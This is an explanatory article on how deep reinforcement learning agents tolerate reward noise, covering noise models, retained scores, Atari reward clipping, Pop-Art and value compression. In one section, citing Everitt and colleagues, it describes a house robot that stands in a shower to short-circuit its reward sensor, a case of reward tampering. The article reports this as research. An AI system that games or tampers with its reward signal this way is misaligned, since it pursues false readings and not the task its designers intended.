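# How much reward noise deep reinforcement learning agents tolerate in control tasks and games

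## The agents, the test environments and what counts as tolerance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, such as points in a game or a score for a simulated robot's speed. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions or makes the estimates used to choose them. Reward noise is any difference between the reward the task defines, called the true reward, and the reward the agent receives. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, trace it to sensors affected by temperature or lighting, human instructors who give conflicting feedback, and deliberate tampering. To measure how much noise an agent tolerates, researchers use a simulated task, where they still have the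 true reward after corrupting it. They train the agent on the corrupted version, called the perturbed reward, and measure how well it performs afterwards.

### States, returns and values

In a simple example task, an agent moves along a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with an exit beyond C. The agent's state is the square it occupies, and its two actions are left and right. Leaving through the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one complete run of the task); every other step gives 0. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always go right". The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at A and always goes right receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. From B the return is 0.9, and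 from C it is 1.

These three numbers make up the value function of that policy, which gives the expected return from each state. The Q-function gives the expected return for a state and a first action together. Going left from B and then right all the way is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, against 0.9 for going right at once, so right is the better action. The sum adds the reward now to γ times the value of the next state. This relation is the Bellman equation, and most of the agents below learn by applying it repeatedly to their own estimates. A false reward enters those estimates through the same equation. If a faulty sensor added 0.3 to every step left from B, that step would look worth at least 0.3 + 0.729 = 1.029, and the agent would turn away from the exit.

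### How the algorithms use a reward

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-function with a neural network that has one output per action. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues stored each transition (state, action, observed reward, next state) in a replay buffer that held the latest million frames. Each update draws 32 transitions at random and computes a bootstrapped target for each, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the observed reward plus the agent's discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. The update then moves the network's current estimate towards that target. A later version computes the targets with a second copy of the network that stays fixed for a set number of updates. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that this keeps errors from spreading quickly. A stored reward can be used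 in many updates, and any error in it is repeated in each one.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy directly and discards its data after use. It runs the current policy for a batch of steps, then estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than the value function predicted. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and it removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction from its old level. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) used batches of 4,000 steps and set that fraction at 20 per cent when training PPO on simulated robots. The value function is a network trained on the same rewards, so reward noise affects both the measured outcomes and the predictions they are compared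 with.

SAC (soft actor-critic) handles continuous actions and, like DQN, learns from a replay buffer with bootstrapped targets. Its targets include a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy, so that the agent keeps trying different actions. SAC trains a separate policy network to favour actions to which the Q-function assigns high values. A coefficient α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward, and many implementations learn it as well. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025), for example, gives separate learning rates for SAC's policy, its Q-function and α. SAC's policy never uses a reward directly, so reward noise reaches it only through the Q-function.

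The same experiments also use three related algorithms. A2C (advantage actor-critic) uses advantages, as PPO does, but updates once per batch and doesn't limit how much the action probabilities change. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a Q-network from a replay buffer, alongside a policy that outputs one definite action. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) adds a second Q-network, computes its targets from the lower of the two estimates, and updates the policy less often.

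### Atari games and simulated robots

The Atari experiments run on an emulator of the Atari 2600. In the seven games that Mnih and colleagues used, the agent had between 4 and 18 discrete actions, saw only screen images, and received the change in game score as its reward. Most steps leave the score unchanged, and the effect of an action may appear thousands of steps later. In Pong, a typical example, the agent receives +1 for winning a point, -1 for missing a ball and 0 otherwise, and the game ends when one side reaches 21. The emulator produces 60 frames a second and the agent chooses an action on every fourth, so a two-minute game takes 1,800 decisions, of which at most 41 bring a non-zero reward. The effect of a perturbation on the zero rewards can therefore matter more than its effect on the non-zero ones. Other games score on very different scales, and training code usually clips their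 rewards to between -1 and 1 before anyone adds noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that optimizing clipped rewards is already different from optimizing the original score.

MuJoCo is a physics simulator. In its standard tasks, an agent moves a jointed body by setting continuous torques and receives a reward at nearly every step. In HalfCheetah, where the body is a flat two-legged runner, the reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and an episode always runs to its step limit. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, PPO trained on true rewards averaged 2,621.2 per episode, or about 2.6 per step over 1,000 steps. In *DR-SAC* (2025), SAC's returns on HalfCheetah are near 6,000, or about 6 per step if those episodes are equally long. Gaussian noise with a noise scale σ (its standard deviation) of 1 is thus more than a third of the average reward per step for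 PPO and about a sixth for SAC. This comparison is rough because the average doesn't show how much rewards differ between good and bad actions, and it describes the end of training. Chen and colleagues note that good rewards are very rare early in HalfCheetah training, so the same noise matters more then.

Two smaller control tasks, CartPole and Pendulum, are also common. CartPole gives a reward of +1 for every step that a pole stays balanced on a cart, up to 200 steps in the set-up of Wang and colleagues. Pendulum gives a reward between -16.28 and 0 at each step, where 0 is best.

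### Training on perturbed rewards, scoring on true ones

In the standard experiment, researchers perturb rewards only during training and then score the agent on true rewards. In Chen and colleagues' definition of the problem, the agent receives a perturbed reward whose distribution depends on the true reward, but the objective is still the true return. Mnih and colleagues had already altered the reward structure for training and evaluated on the unmodified games in 2013.

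The design makes sense because a finished policy chooses actions from states and does not use rewards. Adding noise to a trained agent's rewards distorts its recorded score without changing its behaviour, so experimenters have to record the true reward before perturbing it. For example, if a researcher turns 30 per cent of CartPole's +1 rewards into -1, an agent that balances the pole for all 200 steps will score about 200 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 80 in a log of perturbed rewards, although its true score is the maximum, 200.

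Scoring methods differ too. Mnih and colleagues let the trained agent play for a fixed number of steps with 5 per cent random moves. Wang and colleagues averaged the last 30 episodes on CartPole and Pendulum, and *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* reports averages over 100 tests of the final model. None of these methods is wrong, but the scores they produce aren't comparable with each other.

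The labels that papers give their test designs also need checking. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a library of test tasks, defines "in-training" disruption as occurring during both training and testing, and "post-training" disruption as occurring only during testing. Yet its caption for a "post-training" reward attack describes PPO agents that were trained on HalfCheetah with Gaussian reward noise and then tested without noise. This is the standard design, but the label means the opposite under the paper's own definition. The noise scales were 0.1 and 0.15, which are tiny compared with a reward of 2 or more per step, so the result is weak evidence about tolerance whether or not the agents performed well.

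### The retained score

A true-reward score means little by itself. An agent that earns 900 points on Seaquest, a submarine game, after training on perturbed rewards might have lost nothing or nearly everything. Two reference points settle it: the score of the same agent trained on true rewards (the clean score) and the score of a policy that picks actions at random. The retained score places the noisy agent between them:

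retained score = (noisy score − random score) / (clean score − random score)

A retained score of 1 means the perturbation did not lower the agent's score, and 0 means the agent scores no better than random play. On Seaquest, Mnih and colleagues report 110 for random play and 1,705 for DQN. If a DQN trained with noisy rewards scored 900, its retained score would be (900 − 110) / (1,705 − 110) = 790 / 1,595, or about 50 per cent.

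Dividing the noisy score by the clean one would have given 53 per cent, which is close to the retained score. This shortcut fails on Pong, where random play scores -20.4 and DQN scores 20. An agent that draws its games on average scores 0, so the plain ratio is 0 per cent, as though it had learned nothing, while its retained score is 20.4 / 40.4, again about 50 per cent.

Published results often lack one of the reference points. In one setting, Chen and colleagues divide HalfCheetah's reward range into 10 intervals and move half the rewards into another interval at random (a noise rate ω of 0.5 by their definition). PPO then scores 947.9, against 2,621.2 on true rewards. They give no score for a random policy, so the share of performance that PPO retained is unclear. It would be 36 per cent if random play scored 0, and 43 per cent if it scored -300. Scores below zero are possible in this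 task, since PPO averaged -99.3 with 6 intervals and ω = 0.7. Running a few episodes of random play takes almost no compute and would provide the missing score.

All the scores have to come from the same agent, training length, version of the task and scoring method. Each should be an average over several seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), because single runs can differ widely. Retained scores can exceed 1, or fall below 0 if an agent learns to do worse than chance. They become unstable when the clean agent barely beats random play, because the denominator is then close to zero.

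### Why beating a noisy baseline proves little

Many papers on reward noise propose a fix and compare an agent that uses it with one trained on the uncorrected noisy rewards. That comparison can show that the fix helps, but by itself it doesn't show how much noise the original agent tolerates or how much of the lost performance the fix recovers.

Wang and colleagues provide a clear case. They trained PPO on five Atari games, once on perturbed rewards and once on surrogate rewards, which are corrected rewards computed from the known probabilities of misreporting so that their average equals the true reward. Their noise rate ω is the weight of a noise matrix mixed with error-free reporting. The improvement they report, which they label "lift", grows steeply with the noise:

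| Noise rate ω | Total score, perturbed rewards | Total score, surrogate rewards | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,242 | 17,448 | 70.4% |
| 0.3 | 5,577 | 12,258 | 119.8% |
| 0.7 | 1,494 | 12,806 | 757.4% |

The totals are sums of the five published game scores, and their ratios reproduce the published lifts exactly. Between the lowest and the highest noise rate, the lift rises more than tenfold, while the repaired agent's total falls by about a quarter. Nearly all of the rise comes from the collapse of the baseline. On Seaquest at ω = 0.7, the baseline scored 0.0 and the repaired agent 492.5, so the percentage lift for that game alone is undefined. Summing raw scores also gives high-scoring games more weight, so Phoenix and Carnival make up about 70 per cent of the repaired agent's total at ω = 0.7.

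The comparison has no column for PPO trained on true rewards, so readers can't tell whether 12,806 is most of what such an agent would score or half of it. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on true rewards and plotted their learning curves for CartPole, Pendulum and Pong, and those curves are better evidence of tolerance. Chen and colleagues lead with a similar claim, that their method wins or ties in 44 of 48 settings, but they also publish clean scores for the same tasks, so readers can work out most of a retained score.

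### Noise in observations, actions and dynamics

A search for "robust reinforcement learning" mostly turns up work on noise in things other than the reward. Gu and colleagues classify disruptions by what they affect: the state the agent observes, the reward it observes, the action it sends, or the environment itself, for instance through changes to gravity or limb length. They group observed states and observed rewards under "observation-disruptor", so readers of work built on their library have to check which of the two an experiment disturbed.

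Studies that use similar agents and tasks don't necessarily test reward noise. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests PPO, SAC and DDPG on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, but its perturbations are sensor noise, actuator noise and shifts in the physics. *DR-SAC* varies the damping of a joint in HalfCheetah, and its robust agent stays above 6,300 while ordinary SAC drops below 5,950.

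Results on state and action noise don't carry over to reward noise, which can harm an agent only while it is still learning. A policy takes in observations at every step, even after training, so a bad sensor can impair a robot that was trained under perfect conditions. When Gu and colleagues tested PPO and SAC on HalfCheetah, performance fell quickly as they added noise to states or actions, and most of all when the noise appeared only at test time.

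## Choosing a perturbation and working out what it does to the average reward

Reward noise can hurt an agent in two ways. It can change the average reward of an action, so that a different policy gets the highest total reward during training. It also scatters individual rewards around their average, so that the agent needs more data to tell good actions from bad ones. Experimenters can work out the average with a short calculation before training starts. This calculation sometimes shows that an agent with a terrible score had successfully maximized the rewards it was trained on.

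### The noise models

The table defines six common noise models. Each makes a fresh random draw at every step, and the result depends only on the true reward r.

| Noise model | Reward the agent receives | Average for a true reward r |
|---|---|---|
| Additive Gaussian | r + ε, where ε has mean 0 and standard deviation σ | r |
| Uniform replacement | r with probability 1 − ω, otherwise a uniform draw from [a, b] | (1 − ω)r + ω(a + b)/2 |
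| Deletion | r with probability 1 − p, otherwise 0 | (1 − p)r |
| Sign flip | r with probability 1 − p, otherwise −r | (1 − 2p)r |
| Confusion matrix C | level R_k with probability c_jk, when the true level is R_j | the sum of c_jk × R_k over all k |
| Generalised confusion matrix | r + ℓ(ỹ − y), where ℓ is the interval length and y and ỹ are the old and new interval numbers | r + ℓ(average ỹ − y) |

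Only Gaussian noise always leaves the average reward unchanged. Chen and colleagues tested it at noise scales of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. They also ran two versions of uniform replacement. Drawing from [-1, 1] pulls the average towards 0, while drawing from the task's full reward range pulls it towards the middle of that range. Deletion replaces the reward with 0 without telling the agent, so it differs from a reward that the agent knows is missing.

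Wang and colleagues build their confusion matrices as C = (1 − ω)I + ωN. The identity matrix I represents error-free reporting, and each row of the noise matrix N gives the probabilities that one reward level is reported as each possible level. They use three kinds of N. Symmetric noise uses the anti-identity matrix, which swaps the highest level with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. "Rand-one" noise picks a single replacement for each level at random. "Rand-all" noise fills each row with random numbers that add up to 1.

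The effect of symmetric noise depends heavily on the number of reward levels. Most Atari games have two levels after clipping (0 and 1), so the noise turns some zeros into ones. Pong has three (-1, 0 and 1), and the anti-identity matrix maps the middle level to itself, so symmetric noise defined this way only flips the signs of some rewards and leaves the many zeros unchanged.

A confusion matrix needs a finite list of reward levels. Pendulum's rewards are continuous, so Wang and colleagues rounded each one to one of 17 whole numbers from -16 to 0. Chen and colleagues avoid rounding with a generalised matrix. They divide the reward range into n intervals of length ℓ = (r_max − r_min)/n, use the matrix to draw a new interval, and shift the reward into it by a whole number of intervals. On a scale from 0 to 10 with ten intervals, a reward of 3.9 that moves from interval 3 to interval 7 becomes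 7.9. They prove that such a matrix can approximate any perturbation that stays within the reward range, with an error of at most one interval length.

### The same ω can mean different amounts of noise

Wang and colleagues' ω is the weight of N, and it can exceed the share of wrong rewards because a rand-all row can put some of its probability on the correct level. If a row of N sends a level to the wrong value 40 per cent of the time, ω = 0.5 makes only 20 per cent of that level's rewards wrong. In Chen and colleagues' generalised matrix, ω is the share of rewards moved, so ω = 0.5 makes half of them wrong. In their uniform tests, ω is the probability of a random draw, which may be close to the true reward or far from it.

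When the matrix N is random, one experiment can draw a harmless N and another a destructive one, even with the same ω. Chen and colleagues note that with fewer intervals, the moved rewards were spread less evenly over the other intervals and were harder to correct. A paper that uses random matrices should include them, or at least the seeds that produced them.

### The average after binary flips

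With two reward levels, the average takes a few lines of algebra. Call the higher level r₊ and the lower one r₋. Let e₊ be the probability that the agent receives r₋ when the true reward is r₊, and e₋ the probability of the opposite error. Then:

average when the true reward is r₊ = (1 − e₊)r₊ + e₊r₋

average when the true reward is r₋ = (1 − e₋)r₋ + e₋r₊

Subtracting the second from the first gives a gap of (1 − e₊ − e₋)(r₊ − r₋), so the flips shrink the difference between the levels by the factor 1 − e₊ − e₋. A single formula covers both cases:

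average observed reward = (1 − e₊ − e₋)r + (e₊r₋ + e₋r₊)

The factor multiplying r is the slope, and the rest is a constant added at every step. The surrogate reward undoes both. When the two error rates add up to less than 1, the slope is positive and the better reward still has the higher average. When they add up to exactly 1, the two reward levels have the same average, so the reward is uninformative. Above 1, their order reverses. If the two error rates are equal, this happens when each exceeds 0.5.

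The same threshold holds for symmetric noise on evenly spaced reward levels. With the 17 levels Wang and colleagues used for Pendulum, the average reward is (1 − 2ω)r − 16ω, where r is the true reward. At ω = 0.7, the best true reward, 0, averages −11.2, while the worst, −16, averages −4.8, so an agent that learned well from these rewards would keep the pendulum hanging down.

When the reward has only two levels, the average reward after random flips is always a slope times the true reward plus a constant, because a straight line can pass through any two points. With three or more levels, this may not hold. For example, rand-one noise in Pong might turn 1 into -1, 0 into 1 and -1 into 0, with probability ω = 0.4. Winning a point then gives an average reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while a step with no score gives 0.4. Losing a point still gives the lowest average, -0.6, but the agent now gets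 more reward by keeping the ball in play than by winning the point.

The generalised matrix can also reorder rewards. On the same scale from 0 to 10, with ω = 0.5 and moved rewards landing evenly on the nine other intervals, a true reward of 0.5 averages 3.0 and one of 9.5 averages 7.0, so the broad order survives. But rewards on either side of an interval boundary can swap order. A true reward of 3.9 averages 4.73, while one of 4.1 averages 4.38. This happens because all rewards within an interval shift by the same average amount, and that amount jumps at the boundary.

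### When a positive slope is enough

An agent's expected return is a sum of average rewards, so the slope and the constant affect it too. A positive slope multiplies every policy's true return by the same positive number. If all episodes have the same length, as in HalfCheetah, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return. In that case, neither changes which policy is best.

Chen and colleagues give a positive slope as a sufficient condition for the best policy to remain the best. It isn't sufficient when the policy affects how long an episode lasts. The constant is added at every step, so a positive constant favours policies that prolong the episode and a negative one favours policies that end it early. Two of the tasks in their experiments, Hopper and Walker2d, end an episode when the robot falls. Their Gaussian noise and their draws from [-1, 1] avoid this problem because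 their constant is 0. Draws from the full reward range add ω times the midpoint of that range to the reward at every step.

Even a modest flip rate can change the best policy. In the three-square corridor, where only the exit gives a reward, flipping both reward levels 10 per cent of the time makes the average reward 0.8r + 0.1. Leaving from C then gives 0.9 on average. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks back and forth forever gets an average discounted return of 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1. The best policy is therefore never to leave, even though the slope, 0.8, is still positive.

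### Flipped rewards in CartPole

Wang and colleagues perturbed CartPole by turning each +1 reward into −1 with probability e₊. CartPole has no true rewards of −1, so e₋, the probability of the reverse flip, is 0, and the average reward per step is (1 − e₊) − e₊ = 1 − 2e₊.

| Flip rate e₊ | Average reward per step | Average total over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 80 |
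| 0.7 | -0.4 | -80 |

At noise rates of 0.1 and 0.3, longer episodes still earn more reward, so balancing the pole remains the best policy. At 0.7, each step lowers the total reward by 0.4 on average. An agent that drops the pole after 10 steps averages a total of -4, while one that balances it for the full 200 averages -80, so the perturbed reward favors dropping the pole.

The slope alone doesn't show this, because with e₋ = 0 it is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which is positive. The constant is −0.7, and it outweighs the slope in a task where the agent controls how long the episode lasts.

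The flip rates of 0.3 and 0.7 also make a useful comparison because the variance of a single reward, 4e₊(1 − e₊), is 0.84 at both. If an agent does well at 0.3 and badly at 0.7, the variance can't explain the difference. A low score at 0.7 is therefore poor evidence of a limit on how much noise the agent tolerates, and an agent that kept balancing the pole at 0.7 would be failing to learn from its rewards.

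### Flipped rewards in a game that rarely scores

In a game where most rewards are 0, flips can make most of the points an agent observes false. If the agent scores 1 point on 2 per cent of its steps, and noise flips 10 per cent of both the 0s and the 1s, then 1,000 steps contain 20 true points, of which 18 survive. The other 980 steps produce 98 false points, so about 84 per cent of the 116 points the agent observes are false.

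The average reward is still 0.8r + 0.1, so a scoring step averages 0.9 and any other step 0.1. The agent can in principle still learn which actions score, but most of its observed total now comes from staying in the game. If it doubled its true score from 20 to 40 points in 1,000 steps, its average observed total would rise from 116 to 132. If it still scored 20 points but survived for 1,200 steps, the total would rise to 136. In a game where careful play prolongs the episode, a 10 per cent flip rate can therefore make survival raise the observed total more than scoring does.

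Other noise models with a nominal rate of 10 per cent do far less harm here. Deleting a tenth of the rewards would leave 18 true points and no false ones. Symmetric noise in Pong also leaves the zero rewards unchanged. A flip rate of 0.7 is much worse, because the average reward becomes -0.4r + 0.7, so a step without a point averages 0.7 and a step with one averages 0.3. Wang and colleagues report a score of zero for PPO on Seaquest at ω = 0.7, which would fit this if the noise in that run was symmetric.

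### Errors that do not average out

So far, the errors have been drawn at random each time. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study errors that depend on the state and stay the same on every visit. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always shows the maximum. Averaging over repeated visits doesn't remove this error, because every visit gives the same false reading.

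Regret measures the damage as the true reward an agent loses compared with a policy that knows the true rewards. A "no free lunch" theorem states that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The proof pairs each possible world with one where every true reward r, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes 1 − r and a different corruption produces the same sensor readings. If showering is worth 1 and baking cakes 0 in the first world, the values swap in the second. The agent can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds always add up to 1 per step, so any increase in one means an equal decrease in the other.

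Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising if corruption can take any form. Their other negative result is more striking because it holds even when only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. Under these assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can have a regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. The proof needs only two corrupt states, so with 100 candidate states, corrupting 2 of them can lose the agent 99 per cent of the best possible reward. By comparison, random flips at a rate of 2 per cent would leave a slope of 0.96. An agent that reasons about possible corruption can do just as badly, because its observations don't reveal which states are corrupt.

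Wang and colleagues see no conflict between this theorem and their own positive results, because their noise is random and follows a fixed matrix. Everitt and colleagues also describe how to handle systematic errors by letting the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in other states. If at most q states give false readings, a majority vote works with more than 2q viewpoints on each state, so five are enough for two faulty states. Standard Atari and MuJoCo agents cannot learn about a state's reward from elsewhere. A good score under random noise is therefore not evidence that an agent would cope with a sensor that is always wrong in the same place.

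### Training for the worst reward in a set

Reward-robust training takes the worst case as its target. It assumes that the true reward lies in a set U of candidates close to the given reward, and it looks for the policy π whose return is highest under the least favourable candidate:

max over π of [ min over r̃ in U of J(π, r̃) ]

Here J is the expected discounted return. The protection covers only errors inside the set. Everitt and colleagues considered a similar limit on error size but did not adopt it, because in all their examples a corrupt state could have a high observed reward when its true reward was low or zero.

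In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual sets contain many rewards that differ without changing how policies compare. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ changes every policy's return by the same amount, because the added terms cancel along a path except for the one from the starting state. (A constant reward per step is a special case if the task never ends.) An adversary searching for the worst reward wastes effort moving between these equivalent rewards, so Liu and colleagues remove this component from the reward before training. In a small grid world with an explicit adversary, this raised the worst-case return. For larger tasks, they used PPO with either an entropy bonus or a penalty for departing from a reference policy, each of which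 corresponds to a particular set U.

The researchers' test under perturbed rewards shows how much the average matters. During training on four walking and running tasks, they added a random shift to every reward of 0 or less and left positive rewards unchanged. The shift had a variance of 0.1, so nearly all of its effect came from its mean, which they call the radius. At a radius of 3, a step with a true reward of -0.2 receives about 2.8, while a forward step with a true reward of 2 still receives 2. The perturbation therefore achieves its aim of making backward movement rewarding.

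On Walker2d at this radius, the entropy version of Liu and colleagues' method scored -188 in true reward and the baseline scored -260, each averaged over five seeds. Without the perturbation, they scored 3,386 and 2,862. The method therefore lost about 3,570 points on this task and the baseline about 3,120, although Liu and colleagues conclude that their method degrades less. The gap between -188 and -260 is larger than the reported uncertainty, but neither agent kept any useful performance. If the robot stayed upright for 1,000 steps, -188 is about -0.19 per step, roughly what an agent would score if it had learned to collect the shift.

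HalfCheetah's scores also fell sharply for both methods, while Hopper's and Humanoid's changed less. For Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target, Liu and colleagues trained the agents on unperturbed rewards and moved the target afterwards, so those scores don't show how well an agent learns from a faulty reward.

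## Reward clipping and rescaling: the distortion already in place

Clipping Atari rewards goes back to DQN. During training, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to -1, and left zeros unchanged. This limited the size of the errors used to update the network and made it easier to use one learning rate for all their games. They acknowledged that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

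*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) reports that the 2015 version of DQN clipped both rewards and prediction errors to the range from -1 to 1. Atari scores change by whole numbers, so clipping a true reward gives the same result as taking its sign, but the two can differ once noise makes rewards fractional.

### Why large rewards upset a network

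Atari scores vary enormously between games. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, give high scores of 10 for Surround and 89 million for Video Pinball. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that the last layer's weights and the prediction errors both grow in proportion to the targets. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to earlier layers contain the product of the two, so doubling every reward quadruples those updates. If one game's rewards are 100 times larger than another's, its updates to the earlier layers will be about 10,000 times larger at the same learning rate.

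Van Hasselt and colleagues also measured the typical size of the gradients on 57 games. Across 95 per cent of the games, this size varied by more than six orders of magnitude without clipping and by almost four with it. Clipping narrows the range, but gradient sizes still differ between games because the games also differ in how often they give rewards.

### Ghosts and pellets

According to van Hasselt and colleagues, a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man is worth 25 points and a ghost between 100 and 1,600. After clipping, each is worth 1. Suppose the agent can either catch a 1,600-point ghost or eat ten pellets in the same time. The ghost is worth more than six times as many points, but the pellets earn ten times the clipped reward. Clipping therefore favours steady pellet eating over hunting ghosts, because the reward depends only on the number of scoring events.

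Van Hasselt and colleagues saw this difference in play when they trained Double DQN, a variant of DQN that chooses the next action with one copy of the network and values it with another. With clipped rewards, the agent showed no preference for ghosts over pellets and scored 2,711. A version trained on unclipped rewards with their rescaling method, Pop-Art, learned to hunt ghosts and scored 4,964. With the Pop-Art agent as the clean reference and a random-play score of 307, the clipped agent's retained score is about 52 per cent without any added noise. Pop-Art also changes how the network learns, so clipping may not explain the whole gap.

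Clipping can even remove the incentive to play a game well. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) describes a simplified bowling game with a single throw, where the reward is the number of pins hit. Under clipping, any policy that always hits at least one pin is optimal.

Most games are less extreme. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, suits the design of many Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues agree that this is a good heuristic for those games, though not in general.

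### Why no correction can undo clipping

Clipping maps many true rewards to one observed reward, so a surrogate reward cannot undo it. A surrogate reward can reverse random flips if the confusion matrix has an inverse, because different true rewards then still produce different averages. With true rewards of 0, 25, 100 and 1,600, clipping turns every positive reward into 1, so three rows of its confusion matrix are identical and the matrix has no inverse.

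More data doesn't help, because the clipped reward for a ghost is 1 every time. A reward estimator trained on clipped rewards would learn to predict 1 for both ghosts and pellets. The only remedy is to go back to the unclipped reward.

The Atari noise experiments usually run on clipped rewards, so even their clean agent learned from a distorted reward, although its test score counts the real points. A retained score of 1 therefore means that the noise did no harm beyond any already done by clipping. Anyone who turns clipping off needs a new clean baseline as well as new noisy runs.

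### Pop-Art: rescaling the targets

Pop-Art rescales the network's training targets rather than the rewards. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation s of the targets, and trains the network to predict (target − μ)/s. Changing μ or s would change the value that each network output represents, so Pop-Art adjusts the last layer to keep the value estimates the same. For example, suppose μ moves from 0 to 50 and s from 1 to 10. For a state with an estimated value of 80, the output changes from 80 to (80 − 50)/10 = 3, which still represents 10 × 3 + 50 = 80.

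Pop-Art updates the statistics it uses to rescale targets before it updates the network, so even a huge target can't cause an unlimited update. With a step size of 1/10,000 for the running averages, the rescaled targets always stay between -100 and 100. Pop-Art also reduced the spread of measured gradient sizes across games to less than two orders of magnitude.

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN on 57 games for 200 million frames each and tested the best agent from each game over 100 episodes. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 games. Relative to the gap between human and random play, its median gain was 0.4 per cent and its mean gain 34 per cent. These averages hide very large changes in both directions:

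| Game | Random play | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art, unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Venture | 0 | 98 | 1,172 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Wizard of Wor | 564 | 7,492 | 483 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 60,142 | 589 |

The published scores include no measure of variation between runs, so small differences, such as 20.9 versus 20.6 on Pong, mean little. The differences in the table are too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

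Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the Pop-Art agent's lower score on Time Pilot to its short horizon. The agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and starts the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more over a full game. With γ = 0.99, both agents in effect planned only about a dozen seconds ahead, so the Pop-Art agent took the large reward, and the points it would lose later had little effect on that choice.

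A change of goal does not easily explain the results in Star Gunner and Wizard of Wor, where the unclipped agent ended up scoring below random play. The agent had trained on the same points that the test counted, so it seems more likely that it failed to learn. Clipping can therefore raise the true score even though it distorts the reward.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) shows how much a single agent depends on rescaling when it has to learn all 57 games. Agents with neither clipping nor Pop-Art learned nothing on at least half the games. The running mean that Pop-Art tracked went above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never above 15 in Bowling.

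### Squashing the values instead of the rewards

Pohlen and colleagues took another route and compressed the Q-values. Their function is

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

and the bootstrapped target becomes h(r + γ h⁻¹(max Q(s′, a′))). The agent undoes the compression of its own estimate, adds the unaltered reward, and compresses the result again. DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, uses a stronger compression called symlog. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, define it as symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1). Both functions have an inverse, so they keep distinctions that clipping destroys:

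| Original value | After clipping | After h | After symlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 55.0 | 7.4 |

Pohlen and colleagues' full agent beat an average human on 40 of 42 games. It also learned from human demonstrations and used a larger network, so that result is weak evidence about clipping. Their test on six games is better evidence. When they replaced the compressed target with the ordinary one and kept the rewards unclipped, training remained stable but scores were significantly worse. Pop-Art also did worse than compression in this set-up, and Pohlen and colleagues suggest this was because the demonstrations put large rewards into the data before Pop-Art's statistics had adapted. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compression then became the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari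 rewards.

With compression, noise that leaves the average reward unchanged can still change which action looks best. Pohlen and colleagues prove that compression preserves the best policy if the task is deterministic, but random reward noise makes the task random. The average of compressed values differs from the compressed average. Suppose a final action gives 0 or 100 with equal probability, an average of 50. Its compressed values average (0 + 10.05)/2 = 5.02. A certain reward of 35 compresses to 5.35, so the agent would prefer 35 to an average of 50. For random tasks, their convergence proof requires γ below about 0.02, but they used 0.999.

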